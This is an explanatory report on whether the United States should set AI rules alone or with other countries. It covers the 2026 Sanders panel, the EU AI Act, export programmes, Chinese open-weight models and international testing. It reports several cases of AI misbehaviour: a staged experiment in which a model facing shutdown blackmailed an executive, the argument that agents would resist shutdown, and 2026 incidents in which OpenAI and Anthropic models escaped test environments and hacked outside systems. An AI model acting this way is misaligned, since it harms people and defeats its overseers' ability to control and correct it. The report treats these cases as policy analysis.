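# Should the United States set its own AI rules or shape them with other countries?

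## The dispute of April 2026 and the terms it uses

AI governance means the laws, technical standards and agreements with which governments try to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems, and people in almost every country use them. Each government can write its own rules for the companies in its territory, or governments can agree on some rules together. This choice became a public dispute in the United States in the last week of April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to address a meeting at the Capitol and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected.

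Sanders, a Vermont independent who has twice sought the Democratic presidential nomination, hosted the meeting on the evening of 29 April. It lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke in person. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined by video from China, where it was already 7 a.m. on 30 April. Some accounts give that date, including *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

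### What the scientists said

The subject was existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the talk was about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at every task. Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was exaggerating when he said AI had a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity.

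Tegmark thought the figure too low. In the full transcript, which appears in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he put the risk of ending civilisation as we know it well above 20% if companies continue "with completely unregulated AI". Krueger put it above 50%, "if we don't do anything". Both figures are personal judgements of the risk if no new rules are made.

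Krueger also explained how he thought people might lose control of AI. Companies are building agents, systems that act on their own for long stretches, but researchers do not know how to give such a system exactly the goals they intend, and they cannot reliably tell whether they have succeeded. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could not pursue that goal once shut down. Tegmark described an experiment in which a model learned that it was due for shutdown at 5 p.m., found evidence in the company's email that the chief executive was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. The experiment is evidence that a model can resort to blackmail without being told to, but it provides little evidence of how often models would do so, because the experimenters staged the scene.

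Zeng agreed that the danger was real, though partly for other reasons. He said that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe, and that today's systems could already cause a catastrophe because people credit them with an understanding they lack. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for every one, which is why he called AI a mirror. He also cited the work of the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to suggest that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible. Their theorems limit what any general method of proof can settle, but they don't rule out proving particular things about a particular system, so they support no more than Zeng's "may". He disagreed with Krueger about the outcome, saying that a superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic" if humans first learned to treat other species better.

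Xue's view is less clear, since he gave no estimate of the danger. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, but in the transcript Sanders never asks Xue about this. Sanders asked him whether countries had come together effectively against the threat, and Xue answered that they had tried, but not enough. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the slowness of regulation compared with the technology, and geopolitics. Zeng did name Xue as a fellow supporter of a statement against building superintelligence.

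Krueger and Tegmark asked for different kinds of cooperation. Krueger wanted the American government to go to China and other countries and propose stopping. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of will, since the government had never tried. Tegmark spent more time on American law. He compared AI companies with sandwich shops, which a health inspector can close, and wanted developers to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug and car makers must. He argued that the American and Chinese governments need not trust each other, because neither wants to lose power to a machine and so each has its own reason to hold back. That works only if both governments believe in the danger, which Tegmark acknowledged when he said the incentives would align "once it becomes better known" among national security officials.

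Xue asked for "safe zones", areas in which researchers from both countries could develop safety standards and technical protocols together despite the rivalry. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones get access to AI. His institute's summary of the event adds mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, neither of which is in the transcript. Zeng wanted scientists who speak independently of commercial interests, no AI control over nuclear weapons, and practical steps instead of more declarations. Sanders said that losing control of AI would be bad for both countries, just as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had understood during the Cold War that nuclear war was bad for both of theirs.

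### The replies

The criticism began before anyone had spoken. Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026) dates Bessent's attack to 27 April. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes a social media post in which Bessent accused Sanders of bringing in "foreign nationals" to instruct Americans on AI regulation. Bessent wrote that the real danger to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States "set the global standard".

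This was mostly wrong as a prediction of what the Chinese guests would say. Neither proposed an American law. Xue described China's own regulations when Sanders asked about them, and the detailed advice on American regulation came from the professor at MIT. Zeng did repeat his view that the world should stop superintelligence, which would bind American companies if governments acted on it.

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, had a narrower objection. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and that Americans should be asking about child safety, lost jobs and the effects on communities. But he said they should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party in those discussions". Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, complained that the openness was one-sided,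 because China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus while Sanders was inviting it to take part in the discussion.

Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security", in remarks that the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) transcribed on 29 April. His attack included no argument about AI, but he and Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did address AI policy in a joint statement that the House Intelligence Committee (2026) published on 21 April. They credited export controls on chips with strengthening America's position in an "AI Arms Race" and called for an end to Chinese access to American and allied technology.

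The Washington Post then ran an editorial headed "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". The Hong Kong news agency 中評社 replied in *人工智能安全亟待列入中美峰會議程*, which urged both governments to put AI safety on the agenda of their coming summit. The agency said that the editorial ran the day after the panel, and that it accused Sanders of being as naive now as in the Cold War and of playing into Beijing's hands by trying to obstruct American AI. The Post also wrote that Xue and Zeng had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That is a generous reading of the transcript. Xue mentioned the UN's efforts in a list of international initiatives that he called fragmented and less effective than they should be. He plainly wanted better ones, but he did not ask for the UN to have authority over anyone.

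Jack Butler's *Bernie the Dupe*, in the Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter, is the criticism that most directly addresses Sanders's own example. Butler granted that Washington and Moscow had worked together "to some extent" to limit nuclear weapons, but he argued that the Soviets frequently broke their agreements and that only credible American force made them comply. If he is right, such agreements need credible force behind them, but Reagan would still have had good reason to negotiate one.

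Several critics cited the two guests' official positions, which Sanders read out when he introduced the panel. Xue chairs China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the country's science ministry backs, and Zeng is a member of it. Xue is also a dean at Tsinghua and, as Sanders noted, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Zeng has served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and, according to Fox News, helped to develop the recommendation on AI ethics of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Xue said that the Chinese committee had drawn up principles for general guidance. That is advisory work, so neither man could commit Beijing to anything, but both had ties to the government. Whether those ties count against them depends on the purpose of the invitation, since guests without such ties would have been less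 awkward to host but probably less useful.

Before the event, Sanders told reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Trump was due in Beijing the following month. Sanders's argument is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Americans should not be meeting Chinese scientists, but it does not address Butler's worry that China might not keep an agreement.

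### Three questions in one quarrel

Sanders and his critics were arguing about who writes the rules that bind American developers, whose rules the rest of the world follows, and whether Washington should talk with Beijing about the dangers of AI at all.

Bessent's phrase "the global standard" makes these terms easy to confuse. A safety standard is a stated requirement or test for the safety of an AI system, and it can be voluntary or legally binding. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the government may review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. If one country adopts such a test, others may ignore it or copy it without a treaty. Bessent's confidence rests on reasoning that is familiar in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development,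 and that’s good* argues that standards and international rules tend to follow power, so the country that leads in AI will shape them. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle what the leading country should require of its own companies or whom it should talk to.

Bessent is the best example. On 14 May, less than three weeks after his post, he told CNBC that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance". Yet Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing that same day. Bessent saw no contradiction, because he said the American lead was the reason China wanted to talk.

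Sanders wants both domestic AI rules and an international agreement. In a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he called on Congress to act. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. In September he announced another that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 11 May, in his *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi to agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour and to make progress towards a treaty against superintelligence.

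Other combinations of views are common. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which promotes AI safety to conservatives, calls the Chinese Communist Party an adversary. But he accepts that the government will talk to China, provided it does so "from a position of strength" (Axios, *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*). The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had introduced bills to restrict some uses of AI at home, yet Responsible Statecraft counted Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk. Sobolik's remark concerns American debates about children, jobs and communities, and he did not say whether the two governments should discuss a danger to both.

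The three questions partly overlap. A treaty would bind American companies only through American law. Diplomats call talks between two states bilateral, and a body with many members, such as the United Nations, multilateral. A bilateral deal between Washington and Beijing could shape rules in countries that had no part in it, because others would probably adopt a test that the two countries with the strongest models had agreed on. A treaty of the kind Sanders wants would partly answer all three questions, but an exchange of warnings between scientists would not settle who regulates American companies or whose standards spread.

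### Who builds the strongest models

The argument that rules follow power depends on somebody being ahead. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American bills often define them by compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in training. ("Compute" can also mean the chips that do the calculation.) As of early December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The United States also has a large share of the hardware. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Bessent estimated in April that the American share of the world's computing power had risen from the 30s to the 50s in percentage terms, and he cited studies that project 70 or 80% within a few years.

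China's companies are strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on servers they control. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that matched the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models on some measures, according to SiliconANGLE. American businesses increasingly find Chinese models good enough. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and no government can order every copy deleted.

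## What it means to set the global standard

Bessent's warning about other nations setting "the global standard" was familiar. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, put it more bluntly at a House hearing in April 2025: "If the United States does not set these standards, then China will" (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025). But no single institution sets AI standards for the world. One country's rule can govern people elsewhere through a market law, a technical standard, the spread of a product or a treaty. These routes differ in who decides, who has to comply and what happens to those who refuse.

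### Four routes

A market law applies to anyone who sells in a country, wherever the seller is based. The country's legislature decides what the law requires, and foreign companies can lobby but not vote. A company that refuses to comply can pay the fines or stop selling there, so the law's influence depends on how many customers the company would lose by leaving.

Technical standards start in committees. The main international committee on AI belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and each participating country has one vote. Experts, many of whom work for companies, draft a text, the national bodies comment on it, and it becomes a standard if enough of them vote for it. Nobody has to follow the standard at that point, but it gains force when a legislature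 cites it in a law or a customer writes it into a contract. For example, under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers that follow a European "harmonised" standard are presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Developers that follow neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code of practice have to show the European Commission that their own methods are adequate.

When a product spreads, its maker decides how it works, but no buyer has to adopt it. A buyer who refuses it uses something else, perhaps at a higher price or with worse results. The maker's safety practices reach the buyer only if they are part of the product or its terms of use.

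Governments write treaties, and each government decides whether to join. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and it applies to companies through those states' domestic law. A state that joins and then cheats faces any penalties in the treaty and whatever action the other members are willing to take.

### Europe's law and American developers

The European Union has made the most ambitious attempt to govern AI through market law. Its AI Act's strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly frontier models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold common in American bills. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models to the class.

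Developers of AI models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them as a hostile user would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists open-source models among those covered, so a developer cannot avoid the duties by giving a model away.

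The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale or order their withdrawal, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, including the leading American developers, the 3% limit applies.

Most of those companies formally agreed to cooperate. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes, and so did Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act, but has to prove compliance some other way.

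Security incidents at two of the signatories have since given the Commission its first serious test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had misconfigured the environment in Anthropic's case, which gave Claude internet access. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November.

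On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Reuters also carried the story. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information, so as of early December there was no formal investigation and no penalty.

Both companies' models escaped during testing, which makes it harder to apply the Act. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the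 escapes could also count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission prevails on either argument, European law will apply to safety practices inside a Californian laboratory before the model goes on sale. If it loses on both, the Act will do little to regulate what may be the riskiest period of a model's development.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe without anyone else agreeing to them. She argues that companies will apply a European rule worldwide if the market is too valuable to abandon and the regulator is willing and able to enforce rules stricter than those elsewhere. Companies must also be unable to escape the rule by moving, which is why rules on consumer sales spread better than rules on capital. Finally, following one rule everywhere must be cheaper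 than making separate versions of a product. Foreign legislatures may then copy the rule, partly because their own companies already follow it.

That last condition holds for some of the AI Act's duties more than others. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so if a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission, customers in Ohio probably get the safer model too. But an incident report filed in Brussels doesn't help a regulator in Washington unless somebody shares it. Developers can also release a model in some markets and not others. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable.

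The effect also weakens if Europe becomes less willing to regulate. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a European shift from writing new rules towards promoting growth, including the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to delay parts of the Act. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, so a large fine would also strain relations with the United States. The companies' signatures show that Europe can get American developers to accept its procedures, but it is still unknown whether Europe can make them change a model against their will.

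### Exporting American AI

The Trump administration is trying to set the global standard by getting other countries to adopt American technology. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American technology to foreign governments and companies. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged other countries to reject global governance of AI and build on American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls American AI "the gold standard".

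*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026) sets out the programme's rules. A group of companies must offer a "full stack" of chips and data centres, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The government presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51% of its value is American. Americans must generally own at least 51% of the company behind the model, with some flexibility for open-weight models and for a buyer country's own national champions. Open-weight models from Chinese developers are excluded. A chosen group may get help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licences, and referrals to government lenders, but the programme doesn't guarantee any of these, or a customer.

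In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, for its AI export program, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program because the administration has used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general since September.

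The programme is supposed to spread American standards, but its rules contain few of them. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures, and the Commerce Department considers whether these match American cybersecurity standards "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". The call for proposals includes no request for applicants to test a model for dangerous capabilities or show that it will stay under human control, so a foreign ministry that buys one of these packages gets whatever safety work the developer chose to do.

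The administration is aiming for looser alignment than Bessent's phrase suggests. According to MeriTalk, Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told an industry event that exported technology could encourage allies to regulate in a similar way, sector by sector, but that the aim was not for them to copy American rules exactly. Exports may well have that effect in some countries, although buying a product doesn't commit the buyer to the law of the country it came from. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil doubt that the programme changes much as it stands, and urge the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway.

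### Chinese models in American companies

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the Select Committee on China), published the results of a seven-month investigation into this use. Their main examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

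In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) relays the chairs' figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. He also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably keener on cheap models than American business in general, so the national share could be lower. But the data also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which makes the open-weight share look smaller than it is.

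The committees told Airbnb in April that companies adopting Chinese AI models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. If that is right, American firms are adopting a Chinese standard by choosing the cheaper product.

This argument has some merit. A model's weights carry whatever behavior its developer trained into them, including any tendency to avoid subjects that Beijing censors. They also lack any safeguards the developer left out. The committees suspect Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports their concern that the resulting copies lack the safety protections of the American originals. The chairs also warned that ordinary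 security checks might miss hidden problems. Uren finds this warning vague because it could apply to any AI system, and thinks companies should plan for such problems wherever a model was made.

Yet a company that downloads a model can change it. Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility". It can retrain such a model, filter its inputs and outputs, and decide what the model may do. DoorDash said it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and surrounds them with overlapping safeguards of its own. The Chinese developer's procedures do not carry over to a downloaded copy. Alibaba cannot monitor or repair a copy of its model that runs on someone else's server.

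With a closed model, customers send each request to the maker's servers, or to those of a cloud company that hosts the model, and the maker can apply its own filters and usage rules and cut off anyone who breaks them. A foreign company that relies on a closed American model therefore takes on much more of the maker's safety practice than an American company does when it downloads a model from Alibaba or Moonshot. A company can use a model without accepting its maker's safety standard, but if it downloads one and adds no checks of its own, it accepts that standard by default.

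That control also gives foreign buyers a reason to hesitate. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Washington has shown it can use export controls to switch off access to American models, and that other countries will therefore be reluctant to give up Chinese alternatives.

The House chairs want a law to limit the spread of Chinese AI models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their 12 recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want stronger American open-weight models, which Uren considers the better idea. A ban would cover the government and its suppliers but leave most businesses free to use Chinese models.

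### Who writes the tests

A government that wants others to follow its technical standards needs good ones, and the United States has done better at this. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and drafts guidance on how to test them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has written widely used cybersecurity standards. CAISI has voluntary agreements with companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced the agreements with those three companies.

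In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded an international network with similar offices in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. China is not a member. The network has published three joint tests, which were mainly meant to find out whether government testers in different countries could measure the same thing and get the same answer.

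Testers in different countries can get different scores for the same model. In a 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. Once they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, they deliberately wrote their instructions in different ways, and the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. If the law had required a score of, say, 80 on that test, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London.

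Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise in February 2025, testing how well models follow safety rules in ten languages. It is unclear how far the United States took part. Australia's Department of Industry, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), does not list it among the participants, while Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), mention its absence only from the third exercise.

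The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases in English. The better of the two models behaved safely in about 57% of cases in its best language. The best scores in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a hint that agents are harder to make safe. Two other AI models also judged the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.

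Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity, in which testers from the UK, Australia and the EU varied the test settings on two open models. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process brought almost no extra successes. The agents also hit software faults on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated what they could do.

The exercises showed who gets to shape a testing method, though none certified a model as safe or unsafe. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, while Kenya and Canada had no documented part in running any model. The United States stayed out of the third exercise, which left the early work on testing agents to Singapore and Britain. Adan and colleagues found no joint test after the third.

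The United States regained influence through drafting. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and in February NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) pointed out that their consensus matched much of CAISI's own work. NIST openly stated that its aims included reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence". By July, all ten members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, had agreed on guidance for automated tests. That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds heavily on a NIST draft.

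If setting a standard means writing the text others work from, Washington did so here within months. But the guidance covers only how to choose and run a test. It leaves out the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also gives governments no threshold score for stopping a release.

Washington has another kind of power over foreign testers because the strongest models are American. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their models before release, and had then changed its mind. Two days after the Telegraph's story, Britain and Canada announced plans to coordinate evaluations and work together on technical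 standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They can do much of this without American permission, but they can't test an unreleased American model unless its developer provides it.

### A neutral tester for both countries

MacCarthy has proposed a way to bring Chinese models into the same system. A neutral technical body would write standards for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Approved auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, against these standards before release and certify those that passed. The United States would forbid cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face from hosting a foreign open-weight model without a certificate. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

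A Chinese developer could earn access to American customers by passing a test, and American companies could keep using cheap models with some assurance about the worst risks. Neither government would have to accept the other's law. But MacCarthy does not say who would appoint or pay for the testing body, and each government would have reason to distrust a tester that the other had influenced.

Joint testing is also difficult in practice. Three friendly institutes in the network needed weekly meetings, shared code and shared records to agree on a score in school mathematics. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons would be harder to share, because the questions themselves may be dangerous and a developer that saw them in advance could train its model to pass. Hosting rules would probably keep uncertified models out of most large companies, but they would not stop an American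 from downloading one from a foreign site. The idea is workable as a condition for selling in the United States, but it is much less certain that Beijing would accept it as neutral.

### What Washington can do alone

The United States already governs some foreign companies' conduct without a treaty. In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended export controls to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and tightened the rules for foreign factories that make advanced chips. Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for American licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. They complied because they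 depend on American technology. The rules limit who may use the chips but set no requirements for how models trained on them must behave.

Congress could require safety tests for every frontier model sold or hosted in the United States. The law would bind the three leading developers at home, and most of their foreign customers would get the same tested models, without any other government having to agree. In this sense the United States could achieve Bessent's goal, and it is better placed to do so than Europe, which has to regulate the leading developers from abroad. But this would require domestic regulation, which Bessent objected to hearing about from Sanders's guests.

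The other routes depend on choices made abroad. Washington can subsidise exports, but buyers may prefer a Chinese model that they can download and keep. It can write the first draft of a technical standard, but it has one vote at ISO, and other governments decide whether to cite the finished standard in their laws. A treaty needs at least one other country to sign it. When a company in Brazil runs a model trained in Beijing on its own Chinese-made chips, an American safety test applies only if Brazil or China chooses to require it.

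## What American law requires and how far it reaches

Bessent hopes that the United States will set the global standard, which would require an American standard to spread. As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifies what a company must do before it releases a frontier model. The binding rules on frontier safety are state laws, chiefly California's, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override or discourage state AI laws. The administration's own safety arrangements with developers are voluntary. It can cut off foreigners' access to an American model, and did so in June 2026.

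### Orders to agencies, requests to companies

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Like any executive order, it instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. It places no duty on AI developers. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for ways existing federal powers might override state rules.

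Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Normally Congress preempts state law by passing a statute, or an agency does so with powers that Congress has granted. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that its existing powers displace some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that neither the president nor a policy statement can invalidate a state law, but a court could find that a particular state law conflicts with a federal one.

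Some states have backed down without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed safety rules for frontier developers. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Federal pressure has limits, though, as Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto.

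On 20 March the administration sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of non-binding recommendations. According to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, from restricting the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and from penalising developers when other people misuse their models. On the dangers of frontier models, the framework recommends only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the models and make plans to deal with any concerns. CSET suspects that the administration wants neither the states nor Congress to regulate AI development.

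The order of 2 June set up the voluntary 30-day review in response to the hacking abilities of new models. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and may let officials see it before other trusted partners do, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Some officials had earlier compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the final text rules out mandatory licensing.

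Bessent reportedly played a leading role in drafting that order, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Warren complained in the letter that the review was "entirely optional". The White House finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other governments can hardly copy the framework until it is released.

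On 29 September, after that summer's AI hacking incidents, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a further voluntary agreement, a one-page accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A safety law might require some of the same things. If a company breaks a promise, the government's main recourse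 is existing law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, and the FTC has opened an investigation of several AI companies under that ban.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what they do when a model crosses one of their risk thresholds, and how they protect model weights from theft. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that help with biological or chemical weapons, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control.

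A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure by a large developer to follow its own framework.

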